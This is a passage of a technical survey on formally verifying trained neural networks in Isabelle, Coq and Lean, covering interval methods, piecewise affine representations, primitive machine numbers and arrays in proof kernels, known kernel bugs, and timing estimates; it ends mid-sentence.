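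Weights from ordinary training would make the formula much longer. It has only nine cases because the line classifier's eight thresholds divide the possible values of y into nine intervals. If the 16 hidden neurons each tested a different combination of the four pixels, they could divide the space of images into as many as 2,517 pieces, each with a different set of neurons switched on. For a network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the size of the digit classifier in the earlier example, the limit is 2¹²⁸ pieces, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A proof about a small region might involve only a few of them, but a closed formula for the whole network would be too long to write out.

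### Intervals instead of formulas

Stell (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, describes two further methods for region claims. Interval analysis replaces each input by an interval and calculates with the lower and upper ends, layer by layer. For a network whose weights are known numbers this costs about as much as running it twice, which is why Stell calls it the scalable option. The price is precision. Take the small network from the beginning,

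N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1),

on the square 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The first hidden value is between 0 and 4 and the second between 3 and 9, so interval analysis gives an output between 3 and 13. In fact N equals 3x₁ − 1 on this square, and its true range is 5 to 11. The method is too pessimistic because it forgets that a large x₂ lowers the first hidden value while raising the second.

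Her third method, interval refinement, cuts the region into smaller boxes and analyses each one separately. If we cut the square into four equal squares, the combined result is 4 to 12, which halves the error at both ends. *Interval Analysis*, a 2024 archive entry on which the network entry builds, proves that splitting converges to the true range for functions that satisfy two conditions. A smaller input interval must never give a wider result, and the function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Stell proves that neural network computations meet both conditions. A step function fails the second because it jumps, so the theorem doesn't cover the line classifier, where a box that straddles a threshold remains undecided however small it is.

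The computation needed for splitting also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving both sides of the square produced four boxes, but halving every input range of an image with 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶. In practice, one would have to split only a few inputs, chosen for their effect on the output, and the convergence theorem doesn't specify which ones.

### Costs and likely limits

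The archive entry gives no running times, memory figures or size limits, so scale can only be judged from its choice of examples and methods. Both networks are tiny, though the 784-pixel digit classifier takes about 900 times as many multiply-accumulates as the line classifier. The 2023 paper demonstrates the approach on a third network, which Brucker and Stell trained to recognise digits on a dot-matrix display. Such displays often have only 5 by 7 dots per character, so this network probably had far fewer inputs than the 784-pixel example. The archive entry omits this third network, whose files are in a separate online repository.

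In both archive examples, Brucker and Stell switch the proof setting from the default, `nbe`, to `eval` before importing a network and switch it back afterwards. This suggests that speed mattered even for a network with 46 parameters, though the switch could also be habit. No lemma about either layer-based network uses `code_simp`, the slowest of the three evaluators.

Arithmetic is probably not the first obstacle to proving single-input claims with `eval`. Exact fractions are slower than machine integers and get longer as the calculation proceeds. In the compass network, the weights have up to nine decimal places, so for a black-and-white image the hidden values have up to nine and the outputs up to 18. But if each multiply-accumulate took 10 microseconds, which is a guess, the 784-pixel digit classifier would need only about a second per image.

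The definitions look like a more serious problem. In Isabelle's binary notation, the fraction 41,088,365/1,000,000,000 takes 26 digits for the numerator and 30 for the denominator. At that rate, the digit classifier's 101,770 parameters would take 5.7 million digit symbols. Isabelle would have to build these into expressions and type-check them before it could evaluate anything. The graph version also adds a named definition for every connection. The compass network needs 43 of these, including four for the connections to its output nodes, and the digit classifier would need more than 100,000.

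## Trained networks in Coq and Lean

The larger of the two networks in Brucker and Stell's Isabelle library has 131 parameters. Work in Coq and Lean covers much larger networks, including image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters. Most of this work avoids the kernel's slow arithmetic. Some theorems hold for any weights, so proving them doesn't require computing with the trained weights. Others concern a particular network but rely on a calculation done outside the kernel.

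### Theorems that hold for any weights

In *Certifying the True Error* (2019), Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart presented MLCert, a Coq development that imports trained weights. They used it to prove generalization bounds, which limit how far a network's error rate on new data can exceed the rate measured on a sample.

In the simplest case, a trained network gets a fraction e of n fresh random examples wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of drawing a sample for which the true error rate exceeds e + ε is at most exp(−2nε²). For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, that is about 0.0003.

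The weights don't appear in this formula. But if the sample is the training data, the bound has to cover every network that training could have produced, because training favors networks that do well on those examples. With K possible networks, the chance is at most K·exp(−2nε²). The digit classifier from the earlier examples has 101,770 parameters, so at 32 bits each, K is 2 to the power 3,256,640. With 60,000 training images, the bound drops below 1 only if ε is above 4.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even with one bit per parameter, ε would have to be above 0.77. A useful bound of this kind needs either a much smaller network with coarse weights or a separate test set.

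In both cases, finding e requires running the network on the whole sample. The digit classifier needs 6.1 billion multiply-accumulates for 60,000 images. At 0.15 seconds per image, the rough estimate given earlier for Coq's bytecode machine, this would take two and a half hours. Bagnall and Stewart extract their learning procedures from Coq as ordinary programs, which run much faster. The kernel doesn't check the output of these programs, so the reader has to trust the measured error rate.

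Two Lean projects prove general theorems about training. Training needs gradients, which measure how fast an output changes with each number it depends on. Software computes them by backpropagation, working from the last layer to the first. For the small network N on the input (3, 1), backpropagation starts with 1 at the output and multiplies it by the second layer's weights, which gives (1, 1). Both hidden neurons are active, so ReLU leaves these values unchanged. Multiplying by the columns of the first layer's weights gives 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 for x₁ and 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0 for x₂. These values match the formula for N near that point, 3x₁ − 1.

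George and colleagues, who built the Lean framework TorchLean, prove that backpropagation computes the exact derivative of any graph of operations on real numbers if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so networks that contain it need a version of the theorem with extra conditions on the input.

In *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, Koonce (2026) proves the corresponding result for whole architectures, including ResNet-34, a standard image classifier with about 22 million parameters, and ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. An earlier version of the work listed 30 axioms alongside its 45 theorems, but version 0.8.0 adds no axioms to Lean's own. Checking the smallest complete proof takes about a minute and needs no graphics card.

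None of these proofs involves running a network. To run one, Lean writes out a training step as one program in StableHLO, a language for describing neural network computations. The program computes the outputs, error, gradients and new weights. Koonce proves that each weight update in the program denotes the update he certified. The XLA compiler then translates the program for a graphics processor.

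On one consumer graphics card, three networks for handwritten digits trained in about a minute in total and reached accuracies of 92.10%, 97.81% and 98.77%. ResNet-34 reached 74.14% on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Training the full set of ImageNet networks took weeks on four cards. A proof assistant would be far too slow for this training. ResNet-34 needs about 3.6 billion multiply-accumulates per image, so at the rate assumed above, Coq's bytecode machine would take an hour and a half even to classify one photograph.

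Koonce lists three things that must be trusted without proof: the step from real numbers to float32, the printing of each operation as text, and the compiler with its runtime. As some evidence that these work, the main ImageNet networks came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of reference versions written in JAX, a Python framework. He also compares gradients with JAX through a second compiler, IREE. But the accuracies are measured rather than proved. His theorems guarantee that training follows the right gradient, up to rounding, but they would hold equally for a network with random weights and don't establish what the trained network outputs.

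### A network as a list of linear pieces

To prove something about a particular network's outputs, one can first rewrite the network as a simpler function. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that its inputs divide into regions with flat sides and that in each region the output is a linear formula plus a constant. The small network N has four pieces:

- where x₁ ≥ x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, N = 3x₁ − 1
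- where x₁ ≥ x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, N = x₁ − x₂
- where x₁ ≤ x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, N = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1
- where x₁ ≤ x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, N = 0

*Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) represents a piecewise affine function as a list of regions, each defined by linear inequalities and paired with a matrix M and a vector b. To evaluate the function at x, one searches the list for a region that contains x and computes Mx + b. Neighbouring regions share their borders, so each list needs a proof that the formulas agree wherever regions overlap. For ReLU, the two regions overlap only at 0, where both formulas give 0.

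Their main result is a transformation from a network to a single list, which they prove represents the original network. The transformation builds a piecewise affine function for each layer and composes these functions. Coq's tactic `lra`, which decides linear inequalities over the real numbers, can then prove claims about regions of the input space. On the square 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, only the first piece of N applies, so `lra` has to show that 3x₁ − 1 is at least 5. This is the true minimum, while interval analysis only established a lower bound of 3.

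The drawback is the length of the list, which is also the problem with closed formulas in Isabelle. The list for the digit classifier, with its 128 hidden neurons, would need 2¹²⁸ entries. A practical proof would have to generate only the pieces that intersect the region of interest.

Functions with jumps don't fit this format either, because both pieces would apply at the jump and give different values. This rules out the step function, and therefore the line classifier from Isabelle.

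Aleksandrov and Völlinger illustrate their definitions with a network they wrote by hand. It has two inputs, two outputs and a ReLU, with weights 2.7, 0, 1 and 0.01 and biases 1 and 0.25, for a total of six parameters and four multiply-accumulates. They chose Coq's real numbers over fractions or floating-point numbers because the Coquelicot library supports proofs about derivatives of real functions. However, the kernel can check proofs about this network but cannot execute it, because Coq's standard real numbers rest on postulates and no program can decide in general whether one real number is at most another. Evaluation with `vm_compute` would get stuck at the first comparison.

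They also describe a converter that reads trained networks in ONNX, a file format that most machine learning frameworks can write, and produces networks in their Coq model. Most of the converter is written in Coq, and its core is verified. An earlier Coq project used a Python script to convert networks from PyTorch, another machine learning framework, with no guarantee that the result was correct. A verified converter needs only one proof, while the Isabelle importer needs a new check for each network. Some unverified code still has to read the ONNX file.

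### Fractions that the kernel can compute with

LeanCert, a Lean library for numerical bounds, represents a layer as a list of rows of rational weights and a list of biases. This type allows rows of different lengths, so the theorems explicitly assume that the layer is well formed and that its dimensions match the input. Aleksandrov and Völlinger instead put the dimensions in the type, as do George and colleagues, so that Coq or Lean rejects a mismatched network immediately. LeanCert uses lists to avoid the complexity of such types, according to its documentation.

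The library defines how to evaluate a layer on real inputs, which serves as the mathematical definition, and gives a second version that works on intervals and can be executed at a chosen precision. By the soundness theorem, if every real input lies in its interval, every real output lies in the interval computed for it.

Every layer, including the last, ends with a ReLU. This doesn't affect N, whose output is never negative. But many classifiers choose the class with the largest score, and if all their scores were negative, the final ReLU would turn them all into zeros.

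The interval evaluation uses lists and fractions, which are ordinary data, so Lean's kernel could run it on a trained network. A user could state a bound, reduce it to a comparison of known fractions and prove the comparison with `decide`. This would be proof by reflection in the form described at the beginning. The network module contains the general theorems and a two-layer type for simple examples, but no trained network, so it gives no evidence of how large a network the kernel could handle this way.

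### One graph, several kinds of numbers

TorchLean covers the widest range of networks, with runnable examples that include image classifiers, GPT-style language models, diffusion models and reinforcement learning. George and colleagues designed it to prevent differences between the network that runs and the network in the theorem. Execution and theorems both refer to the same computation graph, a numbered list of operations. Each entry specifies an operation such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, the shape of its output, and the earlier entries it takes as inputs.

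The small network would have ten entries:

1. the input x
2. the weights W₁
3. the biases b₁
4. the product W₁x
5. the sum W₁x + b₁
6. its ReLU
7. the weights W₂
8. the bias b₂
9. the product of W₂ with the hidden values
10. the final sum

The length of the list depends on the number of layers, not the number of weights, because each matrix occupies one entry.

The graph can be evaluated with different kinds of numbers. With real numbers, it is the function that the theorems are about. With intervals, it computes bounds, and with a model of float32 written in Lean, it reproduces rounding. It can also use Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which are fast, but the kernel can't compute with them because it has no definition to unfold.

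TorchLean can run a program in two modes. In eager mode, it carries out each operation immediately and records it, as PyTorch does. In compiled mode, it builds the whole graph first and then evaluates it. Despite its name, compiled mode is meant to produce the graph needed for the theorems, not to make programs faster. For a restricted set of programs that compute outputs without gradients, George and colleagues prove that the graph gives the same result as the program for all inputs and parameters, or fails with the same error. They leave a proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work. For eager mode, they prove that every completed run has a matching graph with the same values and gradients.

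Larger examples can use an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Lean then declares only the name and type of each GPU routine, such as matrix multiplication. The routine itself is written in C and CUDA, and its specification is a separate Lean definition. To apply a theorem about the specification to the GPU routine, someone has to establish that the two agree under stated conditions on shapes, memory layout, rounding and the order of additions. The order matters because floating-point sums depend on it, and a GPU that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Where George and colleagues have only tested the agreement, they record it as an assumption. LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's documentation, also doesn't treat a GPU run as evidence in a proof.

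### What TorchLean's timings measured

George and colleagues timed the refinement of a controller, a network that steers a physical system, in Python and in TorchLean. An outside program first trains the controller together with a second function, whose value should fall as the system moves towards a stable state. The refinement stage then looks for states where the value does not fall and adjusts both the controller and the function. With a width of 100, ten candidate states and one search step, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with its float32 model, some 80,000 times as long.

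This ratio only approximates the overhead factor for a multiply-accumulate. The two runs didn't perform identical calculations, since the loss was positive for nine of the ten candidates in Python and seven in TorchLean. For a network this small, PyTorch probably spends most of its 0.015 seconds on function calls, in which case the gap for the arithmetic alone is even wider. TorchLean's commands normally run as compiled programs, so the kernel probably wasn't involved in the 1,212-second run. Much of that time must have gone into emulating float32 operations in software, each of which a processor does in one instruction.

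TorchLean is fast when it uses the built-in numbers. One test used a single-layer classifier for 8 by 8 pixel images of digits, with 640 weights and 10 biases. The classifier got 349 of 360 test images right. For 318 of the 360, a Lean program confirmed that changing every pixel by up to 0.02 could not change a correct answer. The check took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image, or 50 nanoseconds per weight if it used every weight once. That speed is plausible for compiled code with overhead but much too fast for step-by-step evaluation in the kernel.

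Another test used 30 robustness properties of fully connected digit classifiers from an annual verification competition. Lean's interval method proved none of them in 6.05 seconds. A method that tracks linear bounds proved six in 22.60 seconds, or in 14.21 seconds after tuning. An outside solver found bounds for 13 properties in 8.39 seconds on a CPU and 7.67 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, but its results count as verified only after a Lean checker has checked them. The GPU made little difference here compared with the choice of method.

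George and colleagues call the results from Lean "Lean-verified", but they distinguish "proved" results, which have a Lean theorem, from "checked" results, for which a Lean program accepted some finite data. The competition test is a "checked" result, and its program used the built-in floating-point numbers. Even if the program is correct, the kernel did not process the calculation.

### A transformer with its proof on paper

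In an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Coq developer Jason Gross describes his work on proofs about a small transformer. The transformer has one layer with a single attention head, and its task is to output the largest of four numbers. The proof has the structure of proof by reflection. A program computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and a general argument shows that the bound is valid for any weights.

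But the calculation ran in PyTorch, and the general argument is on paper. Gross told Filan that a proof assistant could handle both. Even in PyTorch, running the network on every possible input takes a minute or more, and with inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Gross also warned that proof assistants generally scale badly on large verification tasks. In his doctoral thesis, he estimated that one such proof would take more than 4 million years to check, and he attributes almost all of the growth in checking time to the proof assistants.

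### Where the trained network runs

None of the Coq and Lean projects above executes a trained network in the kernel. The only case that does is in Isabelle, where the simplifier evaluates the list version of the line classifier, which is tiny and unusually regular.

| Project | Network and numbers | What was proved or checked | Where the network's arithmetic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brucker and Stell (Isabelle) | Compass and line classifiers, 46 and 131 parameters, exact fractions | Answers on given images and, for the line classifier, on noisy ones | In the kernel for the list version of the line classifier, elsewhere at least partly through oracles |
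| MLCert (Coq) | Networks with imported weights | Generalization bounds | In a program extracted from Coq |
| Aleksandrov and Völlinger (Coq) | Hand-written example, 6 parameters, real numbers | The network equals one piecewise affine function | Nowhere, since proofs work on the formulas |
| LeanCert (Lean) | Layers as lists of fractions, no trained network in the module | Computed intervals contain the true outputs | Could run in the kernel |
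| TorchLean, general theorems (Lean) | Any supported graph, real numbers for gradients | Gradients are correct; the graph matches the program for a restricted set of programs | Not needed |
| TorchLean, digit classifier (Lean) | 650 parameters | 318 of 360 test images robust, checked by a Lean program | Outside the kernel, 0.032 ms per image for the check |
| TorchLean, controller (Lean) | Width 100, float32 model | Search for violations, with a bound on the loss over a small region | Probably in compiled Lean code, about 1,212 s against 0.015 s in Python |
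| Koonce (Lean) | ResNet-34, ViT-Tiny and others, real numbers in proofs and float32 in training | Gradients are correct for any weights | On a GPU through XLA, from about a minute for digits to weeks for ImageNet |

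## Machine integers, floats and arrays as kernel primitives

Since 2006, Coq's developers have gradually let its evaluators use the processor's native numbers instead of strings of digit symbols. With the floating-point numbers added in 2019, Coq's bytecode machine takes roughly 0.3 microseconds per multiply-accumulate, about a twentieth of the previous time, but users have to accept a set of postulates about the processor's behavior.

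### From digits to machine words

Coq's unary numbers date from 1989 and its binary integers from 1994, according to a timeline in a 2023 talk by Bertholon and colleagues. In 2006 Coq gained the types `bigN`, `bigZ` and `bigQ`, for natural numbers, integers and fractions of any size. These are trees of 31-bit machine words, so one processor instruction can handle 31 bits. The words have this size because OCaml uses the last bit of every word to distinguish integers from memory addresses, which leaves 31 bits on a 32-bit processor and 63 on a 64-bit one.

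*Extending Coq with Imperative Features and its Application to SAT Verification* (Armand, Grégoire and colleagues, 2010) describes how Coq used machine words without any change to its logic. The logic defined a number of type `int` as a sequence of binary digits. Addition was defined by converting both numbers to ordinary integers, adding them and dropping any digits that no longer fitted. But the compiler for the bytecode machine recognised the type and packed the digits into one word. The machine then added two known words with a single processor instruction, and used the logical definition if either was unknown.

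With this design, users could prove all the laws of machine arithmetic as theorems. But they had to trust that the fast version agreed with the official one, and no axiom recorded this assumption. The words also existed only inside the bytecode machine, so they did not shrink saved proofs. This mattered when Armand and colleagues used Coq to check records from satisfiability solvers. On the longmult14 problem, Coq took 74 seconds, 27 of them spent type-checking the record. A network's weights would be similarly large.

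Dénès proposed in 2013 to make 63-bit integers and arrays part of the kernel itself. By 2019 his integers had replaced the older ones.

### Types without definitions

A primitive type has no definition inside the logic. Coq declares a type `int` and operations such as multiplication, and the kernel has a built-in rule for each operation. To multiply the earlier example's weight, 7,312, by its pixel value, 255, the kernel passes both numbers to the processor and gets back 1,864,560 as a single machine word. If one factor is an unknown x, the rule doesn't apply and there is no definition to unfold, so a user has to prove anything about x from axioms that describe the operation.

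The Rocq Prover manual illustrates this with a proof that 1 − 1 = 0. The axiom `eqb_correct` states that two integers are equal if the equality test `eqb` returns "true" for them. The kernel runs the test on 1 − 1 and 0 and gets "true", so the equation follows from the axiom. The command `Print Assumptions` then lists what the theorem depends on: the integer type, subtraction, the test and the axiom. A theorem about a network would have a longer list, but its length would depend on the operations the network uses, not on the number of weights.

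Machine integers can also overflow, unlike Coq's binary integers. The weights that Brucker and Stell imported into Isabelle have up to nine decimal places. If such weights and the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and are multiplied by a billion to make them integers, each product can reach 10¹⁸. The largest signed 63-bit integer is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, so a sum of five products could overflow. With 8-bit weights and inputs, more than 100 trillion products could be summed without overflow.

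### Arrays that keep their old versions

To reach the 500th entry of a list, a program has to step through the 499 entries before it. An array occupies one block of memory, so a program can jump straight to any entry. However, ordinary arrays are incompatible with a logic, because proved statements have to remain true and a program can overwrite an array's entries. If someone has proved that entry 0 of the array t is 2, overwriting that entry would make the statement false.

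Armand and colleagues solved this with persistent arrays. Suppose t contains the hidden values (2, 6), and a program creates an array u from t by changing the 2 to 5. Coq overwrites the block of memory with (5, 6) and assigns it to u. It then replaces t with a record that t equals u except that entry 0 is 2. Both arrays still have the right contents, though reading t now takes an extra step. The axioms for today's primitive arrays describe only this outward behaviour, in which the changed entry of the new array has its new value and every other entry has its old one.

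Each further update adds another note. In the 2010 version, reading t after 1,000 updates could take 1,000 steps, unless the program first called `reroot`, which reverses the notes and gives the block back to t. Current versions of Coq rearrange the notes automatically whenever a program reads or writes an array. According to the manual, reading a version in which every entry differs still takes time proportional to the length of the array, as with a list. A program that keeps switching between two very different versions would therefore be slow.

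Running a network doesn't require access to old versions of an array. The weights never change, and a program can fill in a layer's outputs one by one and read only the finished array. Armand and colleagues estimate that their satisfiability checker, run as compiled OCaml, was about half as fast with persistent arrays as it would have been with ordinary ones. The gain over structures without in-place updates was much larger. In a proof that a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube is always solvable in 11 moves, Coq must track 3,674,160 positions. An earlier version of the proof, which already used machine integers, took 4 minutes to check, and the version with persistent arrays took 10 seconds.

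### Floating-point numbers and their axioms

The `float` type that Bertholon and colleagues added to Coq in 2019 uses the binary64 format, which has 53 significant bits. Most networks use float32, for which Coq has no primitive type. Floating-point operations need longer specifications than integer operations because their results are rounded. Bertholon and colleagues took most of their 398 lines of specifications from Flocq, a Coq library for floating-point arithmetic.

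A finite nonzero float consists of a sign, a whole number m called the mantissa, and an exponent e, and its absolute value is m·2ᵉ. Multiplying two floats means multiplying their mantissas, adding their exponents and rounding the result. For example, if mantissas had only three bits, 5·6 = 30 would need rounding, since 30 is 11110 in binary. The nearest available numbers, 28 = 7·2² and 32 = 4·2³, are equally far away. The rule for ties is to choose the even mantissa, so the result is 32.

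The axiom `mul_spec` states that for any two floats, the processor's product equals the one this definition gives. The other operations have similar axioms, and three more axioms link machine floats to their signs, mantissas and exponents. Flocq contains a proof that the defined product is the correctly rounded product of the two real numbers, unless it overflows. Together, the axioms and this proof let a calculation on the processor serve as evidence for a theorem about real numbers.

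If the processor's results contradict an axiom, or differ in two places, someone could use the discrepancy to prove a false statement. Bertholon and colleagues left out several features of the IEEE 754 standard for this reason.

IEEE 754 defines five rounding modes, but Coq's primitive floats always round to the nearest float, with ties going to the even mantissa. Most processors select the mode with a status flag that affects all later operations, so if Coq let programs choose the mode, the value of x + y would depend on what the program did before. Changing the flag is also slow, and an optimising compiler may assume that it never changes. Interval arithmetic normally rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In Coq, it instead rounds each bound to nearest, then moves lower bounds to the next float below and upper bounds to the next float above. The resulting interval always contains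 the true value but may be slightly wider than necessary.

NaN ("not a number") is the result of meaningless operations such as 0/0. In binary64, 2⁵³ − 2 bit patterns represent NaN, and different processors can return different ones. Coq has a single NaN because, if it could distinguish these patterns, a user might prove on one computer that 0/0 is a certain pattern and on another that it is not.

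IEEE 754 has two zeros, +0 and −0, and requires floating-point comparison to treat them as equal. Coq's kernel must distinguish them, because 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞, so if the zeros were equal in the logic, the infinities would be too. The kernel's equality test therefore compares 1/x and 1/y when x and y are both zero.

On older 32-bit Intel processors, the floating-point unit could round a result twice, first to a longer format and then to binary64, which occasionally changes the last bit. OCaml always used this unit on such machines, so Bertholon and colleagues wrote the operations in C, with compiler settings meant to prevent double rounding. Coq tests at startup whether the settings took effect and stops if they did not.

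### Tests and bugs

Nobody has proved the floating-point axioms, since that would require a formal model of the processor. Coq's developers test them instead. A file in the test suite, *specs.v*, checks every axiom on all combinations of a list of sample numbers. It also runs each operation in several evaluators and compares the results with those of the bytecode machine. Testing every input is impractical. Even an operation with one argument, such as the square root, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

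In their 2023 talk, Bertholon and colleagues listed two mistakes in the specifications. The definition of "less than or equal" checked whether a comparison had returned `Le`, but the only possible results are "less", "equal", "greater" and "not comparable". Coq presumably treated `Le` as a variable that matches any result, so the specification would have made 2 ≤ 1 true while the processor returned "false". The second mistake reversed the sign in the function that classifies numbers as positive or negative.

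Integers also had bugs. Coq's regression test *uint63.v* contains a proof that 1 = 2, which the bytecode machine once accepted because a bit-shift operation left the machine's stack in the wrong state. Another bug affected the multiplication of 2³² by 2³¹. The product, 2⁶³, needs two words, 1 and 0, but Coq returned 2 and 0. Coq's documentation attributed this bug to the bytecode machine alone. A post on the Rocq forum, *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, reports that the other evaluators had it too, so a test that only compared evaluators with each other would have missed it.

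The Coq developers' list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, includes several more bugs that involve primitives. In one, the conversion test compared the current contents of an array's memory block when it should have restored an older version first. In versions 8.11 to 8.18, Coq could also accept a primitive in place of any other definition when checking a module against its interface. The developers rate the risk as high if the interface contains a primitive, and Coq's separate proof checker had the same bug.

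The listed bug most relevant to neural networks involves arrays of floats, the obvious way to store weights. OCaml stores such arrays in a special format, and Coq's persistent arrays violated that format's rules, so a carefully built array could make Coq run arbitrary machine code. The developers have fixed all these bugs. One open item in the list for version 8.20 is that the separate checker doesn't check declarations of primitives thoroughly enough, though exploiting this would require a deliberately altered proof file.

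### Benchmarks on matrices

The old emulated floats were about a thousand times slower than an equivalent OCaml program. To measure the gain over them, Bertholon and colleagues wrote a tactic that proves a matrix A positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx > 0 for every nonzero vector x. The tactic uses Cholesky decomposition, which looks for a triangular matrix R with A = RᵀR. With rounding, RᵀR only approximates A, so the tactic first subtracts a small number c from each diagonal entry. A theorem guarantees that if the rounded decomposition then succeeds, A itself is positive definite.

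They ran the tactic on random matrices on an Intel Core i7-7700 processor at 3.6 GHz. The times are in seconds:

| Matrix size | Bytecode, emulated floats | Bytecode, hardware floats | Native code, emulated floats | Native code, hardware floats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 × 100 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 200 × 200 | 8.68 | 0.41 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| 300 × 300 | 30.01 | 1.37 | 5.77 | 0.56 |
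| 400 × 400 | 70.19 | 3.18 | 13.56 | 1.12 |

For the largest matrix, hardware floats made the whole proof 22 times faster in bytecode and 12 times faster in native code. Bertholon and colleagues estimated the time spent on arithmetic alone by performing each addition or multiplication repeatedly and measuring the extra time. In bytecode, additions became 174 times faster and multiplications 274 times faster. The whole proof gained less because its matrices are lists, and with hardware floats Coq spends most of the time stepping through them.

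*Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) applies hardware floats to two existing libraries and reports speedups of at least an order of magnitude. One of them, ValidSDP, proves that polynomials are never negative and includes the matrix tactic. In timings from the 2023 talk, the 400 × 400 matrix took 89.3 seconds with emulated floats and 4.1 seconds with hardware floats.

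The other library, CoqInterval, proves inequalities with interval arithmetic. It was harder to convert because parts of it assumed that numbers could never overflow or that users could choose the precision. The changes added 9,700 lines and removed 4,300. Of 101 test problems, four failed with hardware floats because the intervals became too wide. CoqInterval previously defaulted to 30-bit emulated arithmetic, which failed on 14 of the problems and was only about twice as fast as 53-bit emulation.

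### The time for one multiply-accumulate

These timings allow a rough estimate for neural networks, since a Cholesky decomposition consists mostly of multiply-accumulates. Column j of R takes 0 + 1 + … + (j − 1) of them, which is j(j − 1)/2. Summed over all n columns, this comes to

n(n² − 1)/6.

For n = 400 the total is 10,666,600. Dividing 3.18 seconds by this number gives 298 nanoseconds.

| Floats and evaluator | Time per multiply-accumulate | Digit classifier, one image |
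|---|---|---|
| Emulated, bytecode | 6.6 µs | 0.67 s |
| Emulated, native code | 1.3 µs | 0.13 s |
| Hardware, bytecode | 0.30 µs | 0.03 s |
| Hardware, native code | 0.10 µs | 0.01 s |

The estimate assumes that each time covers a single run of the decomposition. It also attributes the time for everything else the tactic does, such as square roots and divisions, to the multiply-accumulates, which has little effect for large matrices. The difference between the 200 × 200 and 400 × 400 times, which cancels any fixed overhead, gives 297 nanoseconds per multiply-accumulate in bytecode and 101 in native code. The slower 2023 run gives 385 nanoseconds in bytecode.

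A simple loop in compiled code needs about one nanosecond per multiply-accumulate on such a processor, so bytecode takes about 300 times as long and native code about 100 times as long. Compared with a well-tuned matrix library, which can perform eight multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on one core, they take about 9,000 and 3,000 times as long. ResNet-34's 3.6 billion multiply-accumulates would take about 18 minutes in bytecode and 6 in native code, if the weights fit in memory and can be read as quickly as the benchmark's matrix entries.

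In the 400 × 400 test, additions and multiplications took only about 0.24 of the 3.18 seconds in bytecode, or 22 nanoseconds per multiply-accumulate. Storing the matrices more efficiently could therefore save more time than faster arithmetic. Bertholon and colleagues suggested persistent arrays, which Coq had not yet adopted as primitives when they ran the test.

### What Lean's kernel can compute

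Like Coq's old 31-bit words, Lean's natural numbers have both built-in routines and an ordinary definition, which in Lean is unary. Theorems that use the routines depend on no extra axiom, but one still has to trust that the routines match the definition.

For a long time, Lean's `Float` type had no definition that the kernel could use. In a forum discussion, Rute, Himmel and Roux (2025) confirmed that nobody could even prove that a < b and b < c imply a < c. The Lean Language Reference for version 4.31.0 shows the kernel failing to verify that 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0.

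As of version 4.33.0, Lean defines both `Float` and the 32-bit type `Float32` in its logic, as described in The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*. A float is a whole number that encodes its bit pattern, with a single NaN. To add two floats, the kernel splits each into sign, mantissa and exponent, calculates with these and rounds the result. It can now verify 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0 without any axiom about the processor. However, the kernel doesn't use the processor's floating-point unit for this, and the definitions run significantly slower than native code, according to the manual.

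Lean's logic defines addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots and comparisons for `Float32`. These operations are enough for a ReLU network, so Lean's kernel could in principle compute such a network's float32 output exactly, including the rounding, for a fixed order of additions. It could not do this for a transformer that uses `Float32`'s built-in exponential, because the logic leaves that function undefined, along with others such as the sine. The manual's proof that the sine of 0.0 equals 0.0 therefore uses `native_decide`, which adds an axiom for that one theorem. The kernel also can't compute conversions between the 32-bit and 64-bit types.

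## From matrices that are easy to reason about to matrices that are fast

Hardware arithmetic makes each multiply-accumulate faster, but it doesn't help much if a program repeats the same ones many times. This happens easily with matrices, because the most convenient definition for proofs treats a matrix A as a function that takes a row i and column j and returns the entry A(i, j). A program that uses this definition directly stores no results, so it recomputes an entry of a product each time another calculation reads it.

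The definition is convenient because most facts about matrices reduce to facts about single entries. Transposing, for example, swaps the two arguments, so Aᵀ(i, j) = A(j, i), and transposing twice obviously gives back A. The product AB has the entries

(AB)(i, j) = A(i, 1)B(1, j) + … + A(i, n)B(n, j),

and to prove that (AB)C = A(BC), one expands both sides into the same double sum. If a matrix is a list of rows, these proofs need induction over lists, and the theorems need extra conditions on the lengths of the rows, as in LeanCert.

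### Repeated work in three layers

Suppose each layer of a network returns a function from positions to values. The program then repeats work like the evaluator described earlier that doesn't reuse results. With n₀ inputs and layers of n₁, n₂ and n₃ values, it computes the second layer n₃ times and the first layer n₃n₂ times, so the total number of multiply-accumulates is

n₃n₂ + n₃n₂n₁ + n₃n₂n₁n₀.

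If the program stores each layer's values, the total is only n₃n₂ + n₂n₁ + n₁n₀. For the digit classifier with a second hidden layer of 128 values, the numbers are:

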